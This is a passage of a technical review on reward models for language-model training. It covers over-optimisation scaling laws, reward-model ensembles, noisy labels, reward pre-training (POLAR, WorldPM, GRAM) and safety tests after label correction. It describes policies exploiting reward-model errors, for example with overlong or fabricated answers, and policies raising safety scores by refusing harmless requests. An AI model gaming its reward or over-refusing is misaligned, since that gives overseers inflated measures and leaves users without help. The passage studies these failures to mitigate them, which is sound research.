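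In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) similarly argue that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one step that a policy learns to repeat. They expect the same analysis to apply to reward models.

### The gold-model experiment

To see where optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's responses at many points in training, and human judgements on that scale would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a model stand in for the people. Their experiment at OpenAI had four steps:

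1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold reward model.
2. Have it label 100,000 pairs of responses, always naming the one it scores higher.
3. Train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels.
4. Optimise a policy against one of the smaller models and follow both its score and the gold score.

The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

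best-of-n: d · (g − h · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (g − h · log d)

Here g describes how quickly the policy improves early on, and h describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

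Setting the slope to zero gives the turning point. For best-of-n it is d = g/(2h), so halving h lets the policy move to four times the KL divergence before quality falls. For reinforcement learning it is d = e^(g/h − 1). According to the formulas, the whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the turning point for best-of-n, or about 7 times for reinforcement learning.

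Using a larger reward model or more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. The benefit of more comparisons is encouraging for reward pre-training, which aims to supply them, but every label in this experiment agreed with the gold model.

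Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this were generally true, developers could judge a pre-trained reward model by its loss alone. But the held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data, so the finding may not extend to a model pre-trained on forum votes.

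Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall in quality by itself. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance. Among responses chosen for their high scores, on average half of the extra score then comes from quality and half from error, so quality rises half as fast as the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses that no longer resemble the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true throughout its training data, and the policy may then write answers so long that it is no longer true.

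Two other results were less expected. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but it over-optimised no more than the smaller policy, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy diverged, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The team warns that this finding about the penalty could depend heavily on the training settings.

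Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation in its experiments and may have made it worse.

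### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

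√(min(log M, K))

The theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. When N is large, the highest of N such draws is on average about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a policy trained on them cannot do better than the best of those responses. A policy that stays within a divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, even if the true rewards are known. The lower of these two limits determines the result.

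The divergence allowed should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, it should rise by only about 2.3 units. Beyond that point the theory gives no reason to expect further gain, and with an imperfect reward model the true reward may fall. The achievable gain also grows slowly with more data. Doubling it requires multiplying log M by four, which means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

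Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired the responses, and varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses.

When the labels always matched the gold scores, the square-root-logarithmic curve fitted very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.972 for the largest. For the smallest model, growth in proportion to √M gave an R² of 0.803 and growth in proportion to M gave 0.571. A plain logarithm gave 0.990, too close to 0.992 to rule out. For the two larger models, the square-root-logarithmic curve fitted better than the plain logarithm, but by small margins.

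The team then added preference noise for the two smaller models. The gold model's score gap set the probability of each label, so a narrow gap often produced the "wrong" label and a wide gap seldom did. The noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same curve still fitted the results, but less closely, with an R² of 0.951 for the smallest model and 0.963 for the other. For the smallest model, the plain logarithm now fitted very slightly better. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out and the predicted pattern becomes clear.

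This noise is less harmful than much of the noise in automatic labels, since it mostly affects close calls and does not bias the labels towards any feature of the text. If the errors were systematic, the law would describe progress towards the wrong goal. The experiments also did not train a policy. They used best-of-n and reweighted a fixed pool of responses by e^(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy but cannot produce a response outside the pool.

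### Noisy labels and ensembles

With less data, even random label noise can cause over-optimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses language models as simulated annotators, tested best-of-n selection on reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels. Noise caused most of the over-optimisation, and the lowest tested rate at which it appeared was 25%. Random flips at that rate would leave the ranking of responses intact if data were unlimited, but a reward model trained on a limited dataset still overrates some responses by chance, and best-of-n selection picks those responses.

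Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to counter this by combining several reward models. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller trained ones and, in half of the tests, 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five reward models, and the team compared three ways of combining their scores:

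- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus a penalty, λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four give the bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give the better answer 1.5. Choosing by mean score selects the bad answer, 2 to 1.5. Choosing by lowest score selects the better answer, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean also selects the better answer, because with λ = 0.5 the bad answer scores 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, while the better answer has no variance and stays at 1.5.

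In the experiments with noisy labels, best-of-n over-optimised against the ensemble's mean score but not against its lowest or penalised score, even at 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop it, which held the policy back so much that it lost a good deal of quality.

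The five models trained on the same data, including the same flipped labels, and differed only in the random starting weights of their scoring layers and the order of the examples. They therefore probably disagreed about responses whose scores the data left uncertain, not about errors that all five had learned from the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their experiment did not test how well an ensemble works when the labeller favours long or confident responses.

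### Whether reward pre-training moves the turning point

If automatic labels were as good as gold ones, the 2026 law would give a rough estimate of the benefit. WorldPM used 15 million forum pairs, and HelpSteer2, one of the datasets used to tune it, has about 7,000. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, is 4.06 for the larger set and 2.98 for the smaller one, so the achievable gain would be about 37% higher. Forum votes are much noisier than gold labels, so the real figure is presumably lower. The law also leaves out the language model's existing knowledge, which might make a few comparisons much more useful.

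The experiments on GRAM and GRAM-R² are more direct. For GRAM, Wang and colleagues generated up to 244 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval2, a set of general instructions, and had each reward model choose one. A separate reward model, trained on preference data from AlpacaFarm, scored the choices. The baselines' scores began to fall once they were choosing among more than about 54 responses (a KL divergence of 3). GRAM's scores held up to the test's limit of 244 responses (a divergence of 4.5).

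The test ended before reaching GRAM's turning point, which therefore lies at a divergence at least 50% higher than the baselines'. The baselines had the same labelled preference data, so GRAM's unlabelled first stage plausibly explains the difference. That stage does not use votes or pseudo-labels, so the result is not evidence about either.

The team also scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on a sample of Unified-Feedback, the collection that supplied the training data. The discriminative baselines did well by this measure but poorly by the AlpacaFarm judge's, which shows that a measure drawn from the same collection as the training data can mislead.

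GRAM-R² was trained on pseudo-labels, and Wang and colleagues tested it on problems with checkable answers, from benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge. They measured whether the answer it selected was correct, so the test needed no learned judge. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model, got much worse as the number of candidates increased. Adding candidates gave it more correct programs to choose from, but apparently also more wrong ones that it scored too highly. GRAM-R² did not show this decline.

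That comparison is unfair to Skywork's model, which had trained on only 77,000 labelled examples, whereas GRAM-R² had trained on a million, plus 1.5 million pseudo-labelled ones. A fairer comparison is with the generative reward model trained on the same million labelled pairs. It did well on RM-Bench, but its performance also dropped considerably in the best-of-n test, which the team attributes to overfitting to the labelled data. Evidently, a reward model can be accurate on a benchmark of pairs without being able to pick well from a long list.

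GRAM-R² differs from this rival in both its written reasons and its pseudo-labels, and it is unclear which component prevented the decline. The team removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on pairs and after tuning, but did not measure best-of-n performance. In the accuracy tests, the reasons contributed more than the extra labels.

GRAM-R² selects an answer by comparing its current favourite with each new candidate in turn and keeping the winner, which takes 99 comparisons for 100 candidates. One wrong verdict can eliminate the only correct answer, so a reward model must be fairly consistent to perform well under this procedure.

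### The limits of these tests

Best-of-n puts much less pressure on a reward model than long reinforcement learning can, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n. That factor is at most 244 in GRAM's test, so the fabricated answer in the earlier example would make up no more than 0.24% of the selected responses. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce that answer 18% of the time, or nearly always if the reward model overrated it by two points.

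Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores, so it selects an answer that wins by a tenth of a point as often as one that wins by ten points. In the optimal policy for reinforcement learning, the odds of choosing one answer over another depend on the size of the gap, so a large scoring error does far more damage than a small one. A best-of-n curve cannot distinguish large errors from small ones that produce the same ranking.

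The gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n is hard to express as a single number. Bai and colleagues' reinforcement learning policies reached divergences approaching 100, more than twenty times the limit of GRAM's best-of-n test. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they advise against using divergence to compare the two. In GRAM's own experiments, reinforcement learning exploited the reward models more than best-of-n did.

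A learned judge has a different weakness in that it may share the errors it is supposed to catch. GRAM's judge and the larger version of GRAM both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the responses. Suppose the reward model and the judge each make errors as large as the real differences in quality, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. When selection raises the reward model's score by one point, true quality rises by 0.5 points on average, but the judge's score rises by 0.75. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the judge's score would rise by the full point.

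Gold-model experiments avoid this problem only by defining the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their design misses any difference between the labels and what people want, for instance when raters choose an answer that merely looks right. Checkable answers, as in the GRAM-R² test, are a better safeguard where they exist.

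## What happens to policies trained with these reward models

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing how reward models choose between finished responses. Few studies use the reward models to train policies, which is their purpose. Even fewer train the same policy twice, once with a reward model pre-trained on automatically labelled data and once with an otherwise identical one without that pre-training. Without that comparison, a policy's improvement might come from a larger reward model or better tuning data.

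### POLAR with and without its first stage

The clearest comparison involves POLAR, a reward model pre-trained to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy. Dou and colleagues used it to train four chat models with PPO, in one pass over 1.25 million prompts, and tested the trained models on 20 benchmarks covering general assistance, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The table gives the average scores. It includes the 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM tuned on UltraFeedback because this was the best of five rival reward models for every policy.

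| Policy | Before training | Trained with WorldPM 72B | Trained with POLAR 1.8B | Trained with POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

WorldPM was itself pre-trained on forum votes, so its lead over the other rivals is weak evidence that reward pre-training helps. But those rivals had at most 27 billion parameters, and WorldPM's larger size alone could explain the lead.

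Some competing reward models made policies worse at some tasks. InternLM2-Reward-7B, which was trained on 2.4 million preference samples without a separate first stage, raised Llama's average for general assistance from 15.6 to 25.4 but lowered its coding average from 70.7 to 59.2. POLAR 7B raised both averages, to 37.0 and 72.1.

To isolate the effect of the first stage, the team retrained POLAR without it, using the same tuning data and the same kind of starting language model. They also trained an ordinary reward model, which scored each response without a reference answer, on the same human judgements. InternLM3-8B was the policy in every case.

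| Reward model used to train InternLM3-8B | 1.8B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Ordinary reward model | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| POLAR without pre-training | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pre-training added 3.15 points for the small reward model and 2.42 for the large one. The small model with pre-training also produced a better policy than the large model without it, even though the large model was nearly four times the size.

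Most of the gain came from open-ended tasks. At 7 billion parameters, pre-training added 6.2 points on general assistance and 5.0 on instruction following, but only 0.4 to 1.4 points in the other four categories. General assistance and instruction following contain seven of the 20 benchmarks and account for about 85% of the gain. The scores are averages over several random seeds, reported without their spread, so the smallest differences may be chance.

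The large gain on general assistance may partly reflect style. It comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which use language models as judges. The policies learned from reference answers written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models, and the judges may reward the style of such answers as well as their content. The version without pre-training used the same references, but POLAR's first stage trains it to recognise authors, which could make it particularly good at passing on their style. Style is less likely to explain the smaller gains in mathematics and coding.

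Testing how accurately the reward models predict human preferences would not have revealed the benefit of pre-training. At 7 billion parameters, the full POLAR beat the version without pre-training by 7.3 points on chat comparisons but trailed it by 7.6 on brainstorming, and the two were level on standard language tasks. Dou and colleagues describe the version without pre-training as competitive on these tests but much less effective for reinforcement learning. Likewise, POLAR's two sizes were about equally accurate, yet Llama scored 3.6 points higher after training with the larger one.

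### What the reference answers contribute

POLAR needs a reference answer for every training prompt, while most of the reward models it was compared with do not. Dou and colleagues tried adding the reference to the other models' prompts, but this produced worse policies, so they reported the results without it. Reporting the better results favours the other models, but the comparison is still unequal because those models had not been trained to use a reference.

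The ablation roughly divides the policy's improvement into three parts. With the 7-billion-parameter reward models, the ordinary reward model accounts for 3.24 of the 6.69 points gained, adding references for 1.03, and pre-training for 2.42. At 1.8 billion parameters, the three parts are 1.11, 1.85 and 3.15 points. References therefore explain some of POLAR's lead, though less than pre-training does. The breakdown depends somewhat on the order in which the parts are added, since the team could measure the value of references only without pre-training.

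The references might have improved the policies even without a reward model. To check this, the team fine-tuned policies to imitate the references directly, using the same prompts. InternLM3-8B scored 56.44 afterwards, almost the same as before. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54.95 to 54.66, and only Qwen2.5-32B improved, from 64.49 to 65.82. After training with POLAR, the three scored 63.18, 60.90 and 70.47, respectively.

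This rules out simple imitation as the explanation, but a much cruder measure of similarity to the reference might have worked almost as well as a reward. The closest evidence is a test of preference prediction, where similarity between OpenAI text embeddings matched human rankings 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for POLAR 1.8B. Training a policy on embedding similarity would test this more directly.

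In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer as 3. An identical sentence scores 0.7. Changing the 3 to a 2 cuts the score to −9.5, so POLAR detects an error that barely changes the text. A correct answer in slightly different words scores −1.3, but one that first spells out the word and counts the letters scores −6.5, although its only fault is that it is longer than the reference. Training on these scores pushes a policy towards the reference's style as well as its facts, so a developer who wants answers that show their working needs references that do so.

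### Forum votes in Qwen's own pipeline

In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues also make a clean comparison, though a smaller one. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's own preference data, one starting from the WorldPM model and the other from the ordinary language model. They then trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, against each reward model with GRPO. The first five tests in the table are the company's own.

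| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 | +2.31 |
| Code | 56.63 | 64.51 | +7.88 |
| Open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 | +1.10 |
| Creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 | +4.55 |
| Instruction following | 61.19 | 66.22 | +5.03 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 | +2.07 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 | +0.06 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.90 | 91.04 | +0.14 |

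The policy trained with the WorldPM version did better on all eight tests. The paper's summary gives the in-house gains as 4% to 8%, which matches the results for code, writing and instruction following but not mathematics or open questions. Outsiders cannot repeat the in-house tests, and the gains on the public tests are small, partly because the scores were already high. The paper gives no scores for QwQ-32B before this training, so it is unclear how much either reward model improved it.

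The gain in creative writing is a little surprising, because more forum votes did not improve WorldPM's loss on subjective tests during pre-training, and writing is among the most subjective of these tasks. The benefit may appear only after the model is tuned on the company's preference data, when it can build on whatever it learned from the votes. Or the subjective test sets may have been too noisy to show an improvement that was already there.

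Wang and colleagues also report improvements over strong baselines when they used the GRAM reward model for reinforcement learning. Like GRAM's other results, these are relevant only to pre-training on unlabelled data.

### Safety after correcting noisy labels

POLAR's tests have no safety category, and the WorldPM runs did not measure safety either. The best evidence on how label errors affect a policy's safety comes from CleanRM, but it tests a way to correct many noisy labels using a few trusted ones, not reward pre-training.

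Pan and colleagues artificially flipped some of the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of labelled responses, and trained reward models on the resulting data. They used each reward model to train two policies with GRPO and tested the policies on three sets of prompts: HarmBench, which contains harmful requests; FFT, which covers factual errors, unfairness and toxicity; and DAN, which contains "jailbreak" prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A higher score means a safer policy. The second column repeats the share of variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. NDX corrects the loss without trusted labels.

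| Reward model | R² on clean labels | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | Llama-3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.354 | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| NDX | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.635 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
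| TrainRef | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

Every correction method led to a safer policy than training on the uncorrected noisy labels. The ranking by R² also matches the ranking by policy safety exactly in all six columns, unlike in POLAR. One likely reason is that these reward models share a design and a dataset and differ only in how they handled the noise, and the accuracy test measures the same quality that the policies are later judged on. Accuracy may therefore be a good guide to policy quality when comparing versions of one reward model on the task at hand, but a poor one across different models and tasks.

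The size of the safety gain is harder to interpret. The table has no row for the policies before training, so the uncorrected reward model may have made them safer, less safe or neither. It also has no row for a reward model trained on clean labels, which would have shown how much of the damage the corrections repaired. A policy can also raise its safety score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, as Bai and colleagues found. There is no matching test of helpfulness, so part of the gain could come from extra refusals. The label errors were also artificial, and probably easier to correct than a real labeller's.

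### Why a policy can learn slowly from accurate scores

POLAR's results raise the question of what a reward model needs besides accuracy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write, the policy improves very slowly, however accurate the scores are.

A policy with one adjustable number θ(y) for each possible response makes the reason easy to see. The policy's probabilities are

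π(y) = e^(θ(y)) / (sum of e^θ over all responses)

and the gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ(y) is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average score. Squaring these terms and adding them up gives at most the sum of π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)², because no probability exceeds 1. That sum is the variance of the reward, so the length of the gradient cannot exceed the reward's standard deviation. When the variance is close to zero, the gradient is too.

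Suppose a policy writes a good, a middling and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the right order. Another scores them 2, 0 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong by ranking the bad answer above the middling one. The gradient towards the good answer is 0.0033 with the first model and 0.33 with the second, so the policy at first moves towards the good answer 100 times faster with the less accurate model.

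If the scores were just compressed everywhere, the developer could multiply them by 100 or, equivalently, divide the KL penalty's weight β by 100. The harder case is a reward model that separates some responses well but not the ones this policy writes. For example, its scores might differ greatly between fluent and garbled answers but only slightly between fluent answers of different quality. Such a model would work well for training a weak policy but poorly for a strong one. Razin and colleagues show that this can happen, and conclude that judging a reward model properly requires considering the policy it will train. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

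Random label noise shrinks the gaps between a reward model's scores even when it leaves their ranking intact. A policy trained on those scores gets a weaker gradient, even though the reward model's pairwise accuracy is unchanged.

GRPO partly avoids the problem because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps. But it enlarges errors by the same factor. If eight responses are almost equally good and their scores differ only by noise, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

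Reward variance might explain why the version of POLAR without pre-training was competitive at predicting preferences but less useful for training. The ablation does not test this, and the difference would be equally well explained if the pre-trained version generalised better to the policy's new responses.

### Judging benchmark pairs and choosing among a policy's own outputs

The sharpest conflict between benchmark scores and usefulness appears in a study by Li and colleagues, who built reward models from Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. They left the underlying model unchanged, averaged its internal representation of a response, and trained a single layer of weights to turn that average into a score. In the smallest version, which has a 2-billion-parameter base, this layer has 2,048 weights.

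The team generated the training labels automatically by taking captions from the web and altering one fact in each, such as changing a red fence to a blue one. The reward model learned to score the original caption higher. Changing a single word keeps the length and style almost the same, which makes it harder for the model to rely on them.

That precaution mattered, because a layer trained instead to rank human captions above a policy's own captions of the same images scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. It also picked the caption with more invented objects in every best-of-n test. This suggests that labels based on authorship can mislead a reward model, since the human caption may well have been better but also differed from the policy's in many irrelevant ways.

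The altered captions worked very well by the usual measure, benchmark scores. The version built on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on another benchmark, VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and training it took about a thousandth of the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. No one labelled the training pairs, though the team used one labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the base model to read.

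Similar scores on one benchmark hid large differences in what these models had learned. The team sorted the altered captions by how visible the change was to CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one reward model on 15,000 pairs with the most visible changes and another on 15,000 with the least visible. The two models' accuracies on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench were nearly equal, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, however, one scored 72.0% at judging hallucinations and 63.4% at judging reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

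The safety category of Multimodal RewardBench shows that a single score can be misleading. After the same training, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to response length, which happened to raise scores in one model and lower them in the other.

The reward models were then used to choose among 16 responses from a policy. In captioning, the models trained on altered captions did no better than the policy's single most likely answer. On a set of hard questions where the policy's most common answer was often wrong, the 2-billion-parameter model beat majority voting by 10.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model beat it by 7.2, although the larger model had scored higher on VL-RewardBench. A judge with no reward training, which used the base model's probabilities, beat majority voting by 9.2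 points.

The training objective suggests why choosing the best caption was so difficult. With few restrictions on the model, the ideal score for a caption y is roughly

constant · log [ P(y as an original caption) / P(y as an altered caption) ]

This score has the same form as POLAR's log ratio of two policies. It is low for captions that resemble the team's altered ones, but it doesn't measure how wrong a caption is. If a policy invents an extra object, the score may miss the error, because swapping a colour never produces that kind of mistake.

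Li and colleagues therefore trained the layer on the policy's own mistakes. They generated several responses to each prompt, used automatic checks to sort them into right and wrong, and made 3,462 pairs. The main check for captions was CHAIR, the share of captions that mention an object missing from the image. Using the retrained model to choose among 16 captions lowered CHAIR by 5.1 points compared with the policy's single most likely caption, and by 4.1 points on a captioning task left out of the training. But the retrained model scored lower on every reward benchmark than the versions trained on altered captions. On VL-RewardBench, its accuracy was 61.5%, while theirs was 66.9% and 68.2%.

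The fall in CHAIR may overstate the improvement because the team used CHAIR both to label the training pairs and to measure the result. CHAIR also checks only for a fixed list of common objects, so it doesn't detect when a caption gets their colours or positions wrong.

A similar experiment with generated images gave the same pattern. Qwen-Image produced 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether each picture matched its prompt. Pictures chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with the 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on altered captions did 6.5 percentage points worse than random. Choosing with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the image generator's checked successes and failures did 5.4 points better, though that gain is uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 10.3 points.

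These results all concern selection, with an unchanged policy. When the study also trained a policy with one round of DPO on pairs of its own captions, the retrained reward model no longer had an advantage.

| How the team chose the preferred caption in each pair | CHAIR after training (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.6 |
| At random | 41.2 |
| By automatic checks | 41.4 |
| By the reward model trained on altered captions | 39.0 |

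Checked labels did no better than random ones. The altered-caption model, which had not helped select captions, gave the best result, but random pairs produced about 60% as much improvement. Most of the fall in CHAIR therefore did not depend on which caption was better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown how the choice of labels affects the policy. A reward model can evidently be better at picking finished answers without producing a better policy, and it can score higher on a benchmark without being better at picking answers.

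### Savings in feedback and computation

Before pseudo-labels were used to train language model policies, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used them to reduce the number of comparisons needed to train simulated robots to walk and handle objects. The reward model learned from comparisons between short clips of the robot's behaviour. A program with access to the true reward made these comparisons in place of a human. SURF added clips that had not been compared, labelled them with the reward model's own confident predictions, and cropped clips to different lengths to vary the examples. The robots reached good performance with noticeably fewer comparisons than the best earlier method needed.

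That result is a direct measure of the saving, in feedback per unit of performance. It is only a loose precedent for the two-stage recipe, because SURF trained its reward model on true labels and pseudo-labels together while the policy was learning, and because its simulated judge answered consistently, unlike real people. Later methods such as SSRM also applied confident pseudo-labels, this time to language models, but mostly measured the reward model's accuracy.

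In POLAR, pre-training the reward model led to a better policy with the same 150,000 human-ranked examples and the same number of prompts for reinforcement learning. The comparison does not show how many rankings pre-training could save while keeping the policy equally good.

Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter POLAR took about 160,000 GPU-hours (912 GPUs for about 175 hours), not counting the compute used to generate the text. One PPO run on a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters took about 1,500 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for about 48 hours), so the pre-training used as much compute as about 100 such runs. The 1.8-billion-parameter version needed about 18,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 12 runs, and gave most of the benefit for three of the four policies.

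For a developer who trains one policy, this pre-training is hard to justify on cost alone. It makes more sense if many teams share the pre-trained model, which is the purpose of a foundation reward model, but they would also share its errors. WorldPM's first stage used far less text and needed no generated responses, but its 72-billion-parameter model takes much more compute to run during reinforcement learning.

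### Reward models that fall behind the policy

In the two-stage recipe, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, so the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses can fall during training.

This can happen without the policy finding a new exploit. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses has a standard deviation of 2 at the start, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the reward model ranks about 92% of response pairs correctly. Training then removes most of the bad responses, and the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.5. With the same scoring errors, the reward model now ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, because more of the pairs are close in quality and it was always less accurate on those.

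The decline is faster if the policy also starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Reward pre-training should help with this, since it exposes the reward model to a much wider range of text. POLAR's pool of 184 policies, for instance, covers many levels of ability. But the pool is fixed, and a policy may write in ways during reinforcement learning that none of those policies did.

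The usual remedy is to keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. SURF kept collecting comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly weekly on fresh human comparisons, which gave them labels for high-scoring responses that the earlier data lacked. Li and colleagues applied the same principle when they retrained their caption model, using automatic checks instead of people.

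Reward pre-training means such updates need little computing, because the developer repeats only the tuning. Tuning POLAR 7B took 16 processors about half an hour, a tiny fraction of a single PPO run. Collecting new judgements is the expensive part. Old forum votes and pseudo-labels don't cover responses that the policy has only just learned to write, and labelling those responses with the current reward model would repeat whatever errors the policy is already exploiting. The new labels therefore have to come from people or from a check that doesn't depend on the reward model.
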